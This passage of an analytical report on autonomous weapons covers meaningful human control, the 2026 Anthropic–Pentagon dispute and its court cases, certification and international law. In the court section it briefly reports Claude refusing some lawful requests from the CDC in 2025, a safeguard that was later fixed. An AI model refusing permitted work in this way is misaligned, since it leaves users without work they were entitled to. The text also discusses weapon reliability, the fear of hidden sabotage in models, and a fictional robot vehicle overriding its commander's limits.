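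This reply works better against the example of carriers than against SUBSAFE, because much of SUBSAFE's work takes place in shipyards, before the submarine dives. An army could inspect software, training data and fuses just as strictly before launch. But water pressure follows known laws, whereas an enemy can change its methods in response to a weapon's design. The SUBSAFE record is therefore good evidence that strict certification can control mechanical faults in a weapon, such as a timer that sticks, but only weak evidence that it can control recognition errors when the weapon faces an enemy.

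### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a public dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Part of the dispute was about how reliable an AI system must be before it may choose targets. Claude is a large language model, trained mainly on text and far more general than a target recogniser. American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

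The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out a largely undisputed history. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these exclusions.

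In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

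In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline, writing that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He also did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. But he argued that fully autonomous weapons would need guardrails that do not yet exist, and complained that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability.

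The statement contains no error rates, so outsiders cannot check how far Claude falls short or by what standard. It is also about frontier models, and a small network that looks only for radars or warships may be much more predictable. Still, the company's claim that Claude falls short is easier to support than the opposite claim would be. Showing that Claude would choose wrongly less than once in 10,000 attacks would require tens of thousands of realistic trials.

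### The government's position

The administration argued mainly about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the exclusions would have restricted it little at the time, but it would have had to ask a supplier if its plans changed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, recalled that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

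The government's complaint has a serious argument behind it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, objects that military operations become uncertain when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over its lawful military uses. A commander planning an attack has to know that the software will work. Voters can also remove a government whose weapons policy they dislike, but they cannot remove a company's management. However, a supplier usually knows its product's defects better than the buyer does, and manufacturers of many dangerous products specify uses for which the products are unfit.

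On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do business with the company. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

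One of the two laws that Hegseth used defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a four-page memo justifying the label, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

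### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, one of which is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract's wording is weaker. It permits use for all lawful purposes and forbids the military from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

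How much this forbids depends on what those rules require. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to control each attack, so the contract might not prohibit a weapon that senior officials had approved under the directive. The contract also cites the directive's requirement for rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing before deployment, which again leaves the Pentagon to decide what is reliable enough.

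OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The testing clause does give the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the human control clause refers only to "Department policy". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) addressed this problem within days. By July the Pentagon was reviewing the directive, which made the problem a practical one.

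OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It runs the model on cloud servers, keeps its own safety filters in place and has cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the contract doesn't allow. Keeping the model off the drone is a strong protection against a drone that has lost its link and picks targets with OpenAI's model. It is a weaker protection if the drone still has a link, because a model in a data centre could choose the target and send it to the drone without a person intervening. The safety filters and staff would then have to catch it. OpenAI could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but only after finding out. OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a risk, and asked it to offer the same terms to other AI companies.

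### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had not shown that the company met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

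A federal judge's findings about AI models are also relevant to weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and an installed model does not change by itself. After the company presented evidence of this, the government's lawyers raised a different concern, that Anthropic might supply a future version with hidden faults. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it for operations.

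If the government's tests can miss sabotage, they can probably miss some accidental faults too, which gives the Pentagon a reason not to let any such model choose targets, whoever supplies it. Sabotage is harder to find because somebody is trying to hide it, but the government still cannot easily rely on its tests to judge whether a weapon is safe if it distrusts them when judging Anthropic's honesty.

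In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June and that Anthropic challenged that as well.

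On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also warned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

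Katsas was describing a real drawback of control, since a model that refuses a lawful and urgent task protects nobody. The San Francisco record contains one example. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. Those refusals came from a safeguard inside the model, whereas the exclusion of autonomous weapons was a contract term and could not shut anything down.

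The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to different threats. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The case is about procurement law and free speech, so its outcome will not establish whether Claude can distinguish a launcher from a bus.

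### Certification

Cummings, the former Navy pilot who studied the Tomahawk displays, thinks the debate about autonomous weapons concentrates too much on keeping a person in control. In her Technology and Society article, she instead proposes certifying a weapon before an army can use it, through objective and rigorous tests showing that it performs better than people do in similar circumstances. She did not think the computer vision of 2019 was good enough. She argues for certification because human supervisors perform poorly under pressure, as the Patriot crews did.

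Comparing weapons with people makes testing much more manageable. If trained soldiers wrongly attack 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles they meet, about 300 independent trials without a wrongful attack would show that a weapon does better. Testers would have to measure the soldiers under the same conditions, which armies rarely do. On Bloomberg's figures, Maven would not have qualified as a weapon against tanks even in good weather. A certificate could allow a weapon at sea but not in towns, or in summer but not in snow, and planners could use it to set limits on place and target.

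A certified weapon will still face combat conditions that differ from its tests, and the certificate may encourage commanders to trust it in places where nobody has tried it. Certification also has to keep up with software that changes every few weeks. A certifier could handle small updates by rerunning the same tests and adding a new one for every failure in the field, although developers who know the tests will learn to pass them.

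The choice of certifier matters a great deal. American regulators let Boeing do much of the certification work on its own 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down. Good testing is also of little use if the service doesn't pass on the results, as happened with the Patriot's known misclassifications. A certifier needs to be independent of both the manufacturer and the service that wants the weapon, and needs the power to refuse certification.

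The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, independently oversees how the armed services test their weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He described much of its work as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The United States can still test weapons, because the services run their own trials and DARPA is funding new methods such as REBAR. But the office that checks whether those trials were realistic has about half as many people, while the Pentagon is buying more software whose behavior can be predicted only by testing it.

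## Whether control fixed in advance is meaningful human control

People use tests to predict what a weapon will do, and limits, monitors and timers help keep the weapon close to that prediction. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether launching a weapon based on such a prediction counts as meaningful human control. They often have different weapons in mind, so their answers are easier to compare when applied to a single case.

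### A drone that attacks after losing its link

An army sends a drone to search 25 km² of countryside for mobile missile launchers. Reconnaissance suggests there are three. The search lasts 40 minutes. The drone uses a strict recognition threshold and may attack at most three times, and a monitor keeps it inside the boundary and away from listed hospitals. An operator watches its video and can veto any attack. If the link fails, the drone may keep attacking for ten minutes, then must fly home. The commander has studied test results from similar countryside. Using the figures from the earlier invented example, the army expects 1.8 correct attacks per mission and one wrongful attack in about 40 missions.

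Twenty minutes into the search, a jammer cuts the link. Six minutes later the drone finds a launcher that nobody on its own side has seen, attacks it and kills the three soldiers operating it. Does a human control that attack?

### Judgement on each attack

Article 36 explained its phrase "meaningful human control" in a paper for the 2016 Geneva meeting. The paper begins with two premises. A machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, does not provide that control. Article 36 then lists what control needs:

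- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability

The drone could meet most of these requirements, but timely judgement is a problem because nobody made a judgement about this launcher. Article 36 reads the law of war as requiring people to judge each attack on a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. It calls programming this judgement into a machine "an abrogation of human legal agency".

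The conclusion might change if the whole mission counted as one attack. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it wants limits on what counts as one attack. Otherwise, an army could call a month of fighting one attack and judge it only once. A 40-minute search falls between a single salvo and a campaign. One judgement could plausibly cover three launchers that planners had already located, but less plausibly whatever launchers the drone might find. The lost link matters less, because Article 36 says only that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for a system that operates for longer.

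*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the same meeting, is more flexible about intervention. Intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. The drone's monitor and expiry time would therefore count. But Roff and Moyes require a human order and a legal judgement for each attack. They also reject general orders from senior commanders as a substitute for control at the tactical level. The two papers are consistent if a machine may stop an attack but only a person may start one. On that reading, the drone's stop mechanisms are acceptable, but it should not have attacked a launcher that nobody had assessed.

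Other writers think the requirement should depend on the weapon and the setting. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a single strict rule would needlessly restrict defences such as the Phalanx. They want human control to prevent breaches of the law, make someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives.

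Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt Sharkey's five levels of supervision. By default, a person must choose the targets (levels 1 and 2). States could agree on exceptions as if-then rules. If a weapon defends an occupied site or vehicle, for example, a supervisor with a veto may be enough. If it looks for new targets in a well-structured setting, a person must approve each one and confirm that no civilians are present. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming call for stricter control. They hold that a weapon at level 5, where people take no part after activation, is never under meaningful human control.

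Under these rules, the drone had too little supervision even before the jamming, because its operator had only a veto. Once the link failed, it was at level 5. The enemy's jammer changed the status of the attack because the operator could no longer stop it, even though the weapon, its limits and the commander's knowledge stayed the same. A drone built to these rules would hold fire as soon as it lost contact.

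### Judgement before launch

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) begins with weapons that armies already use. People have used weapons they could not call back since they first threw rocks, and have lacked a full view of their targets since at least the catapult. A fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but still uses knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether to fire. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that meaningful human control has three components. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They need enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon must be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that people can control its use effectively.

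None of this requires the ability to recall a weapon, so the drone's commander may well have been in control. But the historical examples support the drone less than they support a guided missile, because a rock does not choose among targets and the pilot fires at a particular aircraft that a radar has found. When the think tank behind the paper presented these ideas in Geneva a month later, it described them in its statement as an account of control over "weapons that are not autonomous". CNAS (2015) left open whether states should adopt the standard.

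The Dutch government advocated what became known as the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Roorda defends NATO's targeting procedures on similar grounds. On this view, people controlled the drone's attack because they chose the weapon, the area, the type of target and the conditions for breaking off. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that planning helps little when a weapon pursues targets of opportunity, and that relying on it is especially worrying where civilians are present.

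The history of the British Brimstone missile supports their objection. An early version could search for vehicles in an area its crew had set, but this did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that would let a person mark the target with a laser. It had thorough planning procedures, but had evidently decided that they were not enough in Afghanistan.

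In a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not represent the organisation's own position, legal scholar Tim McFarland argues that autonomous control is a form of human control, whether or not anyone can intervene. He reasons that a weapon's control system is a computer running software that people wrote, so an army deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon is choosing between a live human decision and a decision process that humans defined earlier.

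The fact that a weapon carries out its designer's decisions does not by itself show that it is under meaningful human control. By that test, a naval mine is under human control for as long as it works. The argument is also less convincing for target-recognition software trained by machine learning, because nobody wrote the rules by which it tells a launcher from a truck. When a reader raised the problem of learning, McFarland replied that developers would have to constrain and verify what a weapon could learn. He left open whether they must foresee every change in the weapon's behaviour or only keep that behaviour within acceptable limits.

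His definition of *meaningful* control is more demanding. It requires whatever human or technical measures are necessary to ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and all legal and ethical constraints. An army may use autonomy only as far as it can show that the weapon meets those constraints. Whether the drone passes this test depends on the evidence from trials, and 30,000 trials in the wrong conditions would not be enough.

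Hepworth and colleagues, who want officers to command autonomous weapons much as they command subordinates, credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt. Devitt had a more specific proposal, "advance control directives", which would set out beforehand what a weapon may do in a range of situations. Devitt modelled them on the instructions patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves. The drone's orders for a lost link are much like such a directive, so its attack would count as commanded.

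Human command could also excuse attacks that the limits forbid. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate human command with a fictional robot vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves when the message arrives. The authors present this as disciplined initiative.

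A drone with the same freedom might follow a launcher 300 metres past its boundary because it inferred that the commander wanted the launcher destroyed. Breaking the limit may save the wounded soldier, but the drone's boundary may be the reason the commander could lawfully launch it. Hepworth and colleagues also require communication between commander and robot for human command. Their model therefore fits a weapon with an intermittent link better than one with no link, unless the weapon never overrides its limits.

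### Reasons the weapon can respond to

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe fear of open spaces may recognise a reason to leave the house, such as someone outside needing help, but be unable to act on it. The paper extends the theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and sets two conditions for meaningful control.

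The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its environment. Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge helps explain this condition. Suppose a weapon's software reports that no children are near the target. It tracks that fact only if it would have reported children had they been there. A correct answer is not enough, because a network that treats sand as a sign of a tank may classify most of its pictures correctly while tracking sand instead of tanks.

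The verdict on the drone therefore depends on what it would have done if things had been different. If the launcher had been outside the boundary, the monitor would have blocked the attack. If the object had been a civilian truck, the recogniser would probably have rejected it. But the drone would still have attacked if a family had been sheltering beside the launcher, or if a ceasefire had begun after the link failed. It could respond to only some of the reasons that mattered, and this counts against the attack even though there was no family and no ceasefire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability, but they don't say where it should be.

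They also leave open whose reasons count. A weapon may be under meaningful human control without following its operator, if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of others, such as its designers or legislators. This makes it hard to say whether the drone should have followed the plan or the commander's latest wishes. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account to make it easier for designers to apply.

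The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions when they crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, people can be responsible for what a weapon does after they can no longer affect it. A commander who has studied the drone's tests probably meets this condition, but one who took it from storage without learning its error rate might not. The developers may not meet it either, since they may know nothing about the place where the army will use the drone.

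### A launcher that someone had already found

Suppose instead that a person located this launcher and judged it a lawful target a few minutes before launch, and the drone then attacked it without a link. None of the authors discusses this drone, so the verdicts below come from applying their accounts to it.

| Account | Someone had already judged this launcher | The drone found the launcher itself |
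|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably controlled | Not controlled, unless the whole search counts as one attack |
| Roff and Moyes | Probably controlled | As for Article 36 |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Probably controlled, because a person chose the target | Not controlled |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled | Controlled if the information and tests were good enough |
| Dutch government | Controlled | Controlled through planning |
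| McFarland | Controlled | Controlled, and meaningfully so if tests show that the constraints hold |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Commanded | Commanded if the drone stayed within its orders |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on whether it would have held fire for civilians | Depends on the same thing |

The attack on the launcher that someone had already assessed would be acceptable under nearly every account of meaningful human control, even though nobody could have called it off. Losing the link to the operator in the last minutes is therefore less controversial than letting a weapon find its own targets. The widely used drones that lock on to an object an operator has chosen are generally accepted, but the few that select their own targets are disputed.

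### Who can fairly be blamed

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Programmers cannot fairly be blamed if they warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes. Nor can a commander be fairly blamed for a choice the commander did not control, and a machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

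*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes a legal version of the argument. It argues that a commander would escape direct liability because the weapon acted independently. Command responsibility, which holds commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, would usually not apply either, because nobody can prevent or punish a robot's actions in that way.

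Suppose the drone had mistaken a farmer's truck for a launcher and killed the driver. If the commander knew that the tests were done on a different kind of terrain and launched anyway, the commander is to blame. If the manufacturer concealed failures in the tests, its managers are to blame. But everyone may have worked carefully, and the truck may have been the one in 500 that the recogniser wrongly accepts. Then nobody is to blame for a crime, much as nobody may be to blame when a well-aimed shell falls short and hits a house.

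Sparrow's argument is strongest when people cannot say how often such errors will happen. A commander who knowingly accepts a small, well-measured risk is responsible for accepting it. Launching a weapon whose error rate nobody can estimate may be reckless, but prosecutors could struggle to prove it, especially if developers and testers had assured the commander that the weapon was safe. Tight limits reduce the gap by making outcomes easier to foresee, but a fault shared by every copy of the software could still kill many people without anyone having been careless.

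A live operator does not remove the problem either. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot shootings of 2003 as a real example of an accountability gap, even though people were supervising those batteries.

Laws could give people clearer duties at launch. Human Rights Watch and IHRC suggest that if meaningful human control were a legal requirement, a court could convict a commander for using a weapon without it, even if the weapon harmed nobody. A state could apply the same approach to control fixed in advance by making it an offence to launch a weapon without the required tests, limits and expiry time. Any officer named as responsible would need the test results and the power to refuse the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming someone who lacks the relevant control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

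### A decision about this person

Even if the weapon never hit a civilian, critics could object that the commander decided to attack any launcher in the area but never considered these three soldiers. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over life and death.

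Human Rights Watch and IHRC, quoting Heyns in support, argue that letting a machine decide who dies denies people's dignity, because a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means. People can feel empathy, which may stop them from killing. The Holy See made a related point at the Geneva meeting in 2015: "Prudential judgement cannot be put into algorithms." Prudential judgement here meant the ability to apply general principles and past experience to a particular situation.

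One reply is that war has never met this standard, since gunners who shell a trench rarely know who is in it. But the gunners decide to attack the people in that trench at that time, while the drone's commander did not know whether it would find anyone. Mines are a closer comparison, since whoever lays one makes no decision about the person who later steps on it. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but largely because they harm civilians, so the ban only weakly supports the dignity argument.

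Heyns limited the objection when he complained that delegating the decision "precludes a moment of deliberation in those cases where it may be feasible". A ship's crew with two seconds to stop a missile has no time to deliberate, and no one is aboard the missile whose life they would need to consider. The drone's operator could have deliberated until the link failed. After that, the army could only let the drone attack without deliberation or call off the attack. Anyone who accepts the dignity argument has a strong reason to make the drone hold fire after the link fails.

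The argument also requires much more than a person in the loop. An operator who approves a target in 20 seconds based on a name and a score has hardly considered the target's life. Human feelings also do not always restrain violence. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has argued that robots would not commit atrocities out of fear, anger or revenge.

Still, a live operator can show mercy in ways that are hard to reproduce with rules fixed in advance. Suppose the launcher's crew had started to walk away without clearly surrendering. An operator might let them go even if the law permitted an attack. The drone could spare them only if someone had foreseen the situation and the drone's sensors could recognise it.

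McFarland suggests using arguments like these to justify a separate requirement for human involvement, not to define control. This seems right, because the arguments would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon, which could do exactly what its commander wanted and still kill people whom nobody had considered.

### A standard that engineers can use

Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a definition, "meaningful human control" may be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that shifts the debate to what "meaningful" means. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. It chose "meaningful" to mark a threshold that states still had to negotiate. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a diplomatic advantage in this "constructive ambiguity", because it lets states with different positions discuss the same idea.

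Engineers cannot build for meaningful human control without knowing which account of it to follow, because the accounts require different work. To satisfy Article 36, they would need to let a person make a timely decision on each target. To satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini, they would also have to make the drone hold fire whenever it lost contact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition would require them to work on detecting bystanders, while Horowitz and Scharre's components would require better tests and training. A manufacturer told only to ensure meaningful human control could do one of these things, skip the others and say it had complied.

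More specific tests are possible. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook recommends judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. For the drone, time would cover a 40-minute search and ten minutes of authority without a link, and geography would be an area of 25 km². The false-acceptance rate would be a natural measure of discernment. Engineers can design to figures like these, and inspectors can check them.

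The objection that "meaningful human control" is vague is therefore strong against the phrase by itself, but much weaker against a rule with numbers in it. Someone still has to choose the numbers, and the choice depends on how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that where to draw the line will be a political decision rather than a purely technical one.

### The cost of approving every attack

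Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts that a person who must approve each attack has meaningful control. But she objects that requiring this approval "negates the added advantage of autonomous capabilities", because machines can select targets faster than people and perhaps with fewer mistakes. Hepworth and colleagues object to direct human control for much the same reason.

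This is largely true of missile defence, of weapons that must find new targets without a link, and of large groups of weapons controlled by one operator. It is much less true of most drones in Ukraine, which gain their accuracy after an operator has chosen the target.

Trabucco begins by imagining a Reaper drone that asks permission to strike a vehicle before it reaches a residential area. The operator is still deliberating when time has nearly run out, so the drone fires without an answer and kills six non-combatants. Trabucco uses the case to shift attention from the operator to the developers and planners who made earlier decisions. Those decisions do explain the deaths, because someone designed or authorised a drone that fires if the operator doesn't answer in time. But the case is also a good argument for requiring approval, because a drone that held fire by default would have lost the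 army a target but spared six people.

Holding fire for ten minutes, a quarter of its search, would prevent the drone that hunts launchers from making an estimated average of 0.45 correct attacks and about 0.006 wrongful ones. If the army lost the link halfway through each of 1,000 such missions, letting the drones keep attacking for ten minutes would destroy about 450 more launchers and cause about six wrongful attacks. If there were ten times as much civilian traffic as planners assumed, there would be about 60 wrongful attacks. A commander might accept six but refuse 60, and could not learn during the missions which figure was right.

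### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Horowitz and Scharre's verdict depends on how much the commander knew and how well the tests predicted the weapon's behaviour, while McFarland's depends on whether anyone can show that the weapon stays within its constraints. Better trials could change both verdicts. So could evidence that supervisors of such drones rarely stop wrongful attacks, because losing the link to a supervisor would then matter less.

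Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because people want control for different purposes. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school of thought that treats meaningful human control as a way to make sure weapons comply with existing law, and another that treats it as an additional principle, so that a weapon without it would be unlawful even if its attacks met every other legal requirement. Sparrow wants someone who can answer for deaths, and Asaro wants a person to have decided on each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini want control to serve all of these purposes, so they allow few exceptions.

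If engineers reduced the drone's rate of wrongful attacks to zero, people who want control for the sake of legal compliance would have little left to object to, and there would be no wrongful deaths for anyone to answer for. But Asaro's objection would be as strong as before, and so would that of Article 36, which says its objection does not depend on what future weapons can do. If instead an operator with a good view and plenty of time approved every attack but made more mistakes than the drone, the arrangement would satisfy Asaro but protect fewer civilians.

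Control fixed in advance can therefore be meaningful for someone who cares mainly about a weapon's effects, provided the weapon behaves predictably where it operates. It can also meet much of the demand for accountability if the law gives people enforceable duties before launch. But it cannot provide a judgement about a particular person whom nobody knew the weapon would find. States that want such a judgement could require it separately, as McFarland suggests, and apply the requirement only where people are at risk. The same drone could then attack an unattended radar after losing its link, but not a launcher while its crew was there, so it would have to be able to tell whether anyone was present.

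## National and international rules on unsupervised weapons

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons or requires a person to judge each target. States instead apply older rules, chiefly those of the 1977 Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and Turkey never joined the protocol, but customary law, which binds every state, contains many of the same duties.

### The duty to cancel an attack

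An army can carry out most of these duties before launch. Commanders can check that a class of target is military, estimate the civilian harm and choose the least harmful weapon. But one duty in Article 57 of the protocol continues during the attack, which "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm is likely to be excessive. The article does not specify who must cancel the attack, or to whom the facts must become apparent.

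For example, a drone that searches for missile launchers might be allowed to keep attacking for ten minutes after losing its link. If a satellite image shows the commander five minutes later that refugees have stopped beside a launcher in the search area, the commander has reason to cancel the attack but can't, because the link is down.

On one reading, the commander breaks no rule by failing to stop the drone. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. The rule in the Red Cross's study of customary law likewise requires each side to do "everything feasible". This reading explains why artillery is lawful even though nobody can recall a shell. Taken alone, though, it would give armies a reason to leave the radio out of a weapon, because a commander who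 cannot see or stop a weapon would have fewer duties than one who can.

A second reading avoids this result because it covers the planning of the attack. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians and feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. An army that could have kept a way to stop the drone may have broken those duties at launch, even if it could do nothing once the refugees appeared.

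In the last week of the Geneva talks, states argued over a proposed phrase that would have required people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The objection is sound for a naval gun but much weaker for a drone that searches for 40 minutes. States usually define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Jamming may make a radio link infeasible, but an army can still fit a timer or shorten the search.

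Under a third reading, the weapon itself can cancel the attack. Engineers arrange the cancellation in advance, for example by programming a drone to break off when it detects a red cross. Israel told the group that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Programmed cancellation works only for facts that the weapon's sensors can detect, so it doesn't help the refugees if only the satellite has detected them.

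The ICRC told the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The British delegation cited Article 57 for a similar view, in which people judge the expected effects and then use "measures of control" to carry out that judgement. Both positions could allow an unsupervised weapon if limits on the weapon keep its effects within those the commander assessed.

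The first two readings are the most compatible with each other. The duty to cancel an attack cannot require the impossible, but the duty to take precautions covers the decision to make cancellation impossible. That decision becomes harder to justify as the unsupervised period gets longer.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by this article but has reviewed its weapons since 1974. States do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders seldom know what the reviewers asked.

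Legal reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. If they approve it only for some places, planners need to receive that condition along with the weapon. For a drone that uses machine learning to recognise targets, the reviewers also depend on test results.

Updates make weapons harder to review. The December 2025 draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems called for a new review whenever a change significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. For a target-recognition system that uses machine learning, that could mean a new review every few weeks.

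It may also be unclear what the lawyers should review. Under the September definition, components that merely operate together can form a weapon. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that sensors and other equipment might then need an Article 36 review because they could feed information to an autonomous weapon. An example would be a surveillance aircraft that sends images to a drone swarm. Sari adds that states may not have intended this.

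### The American directive

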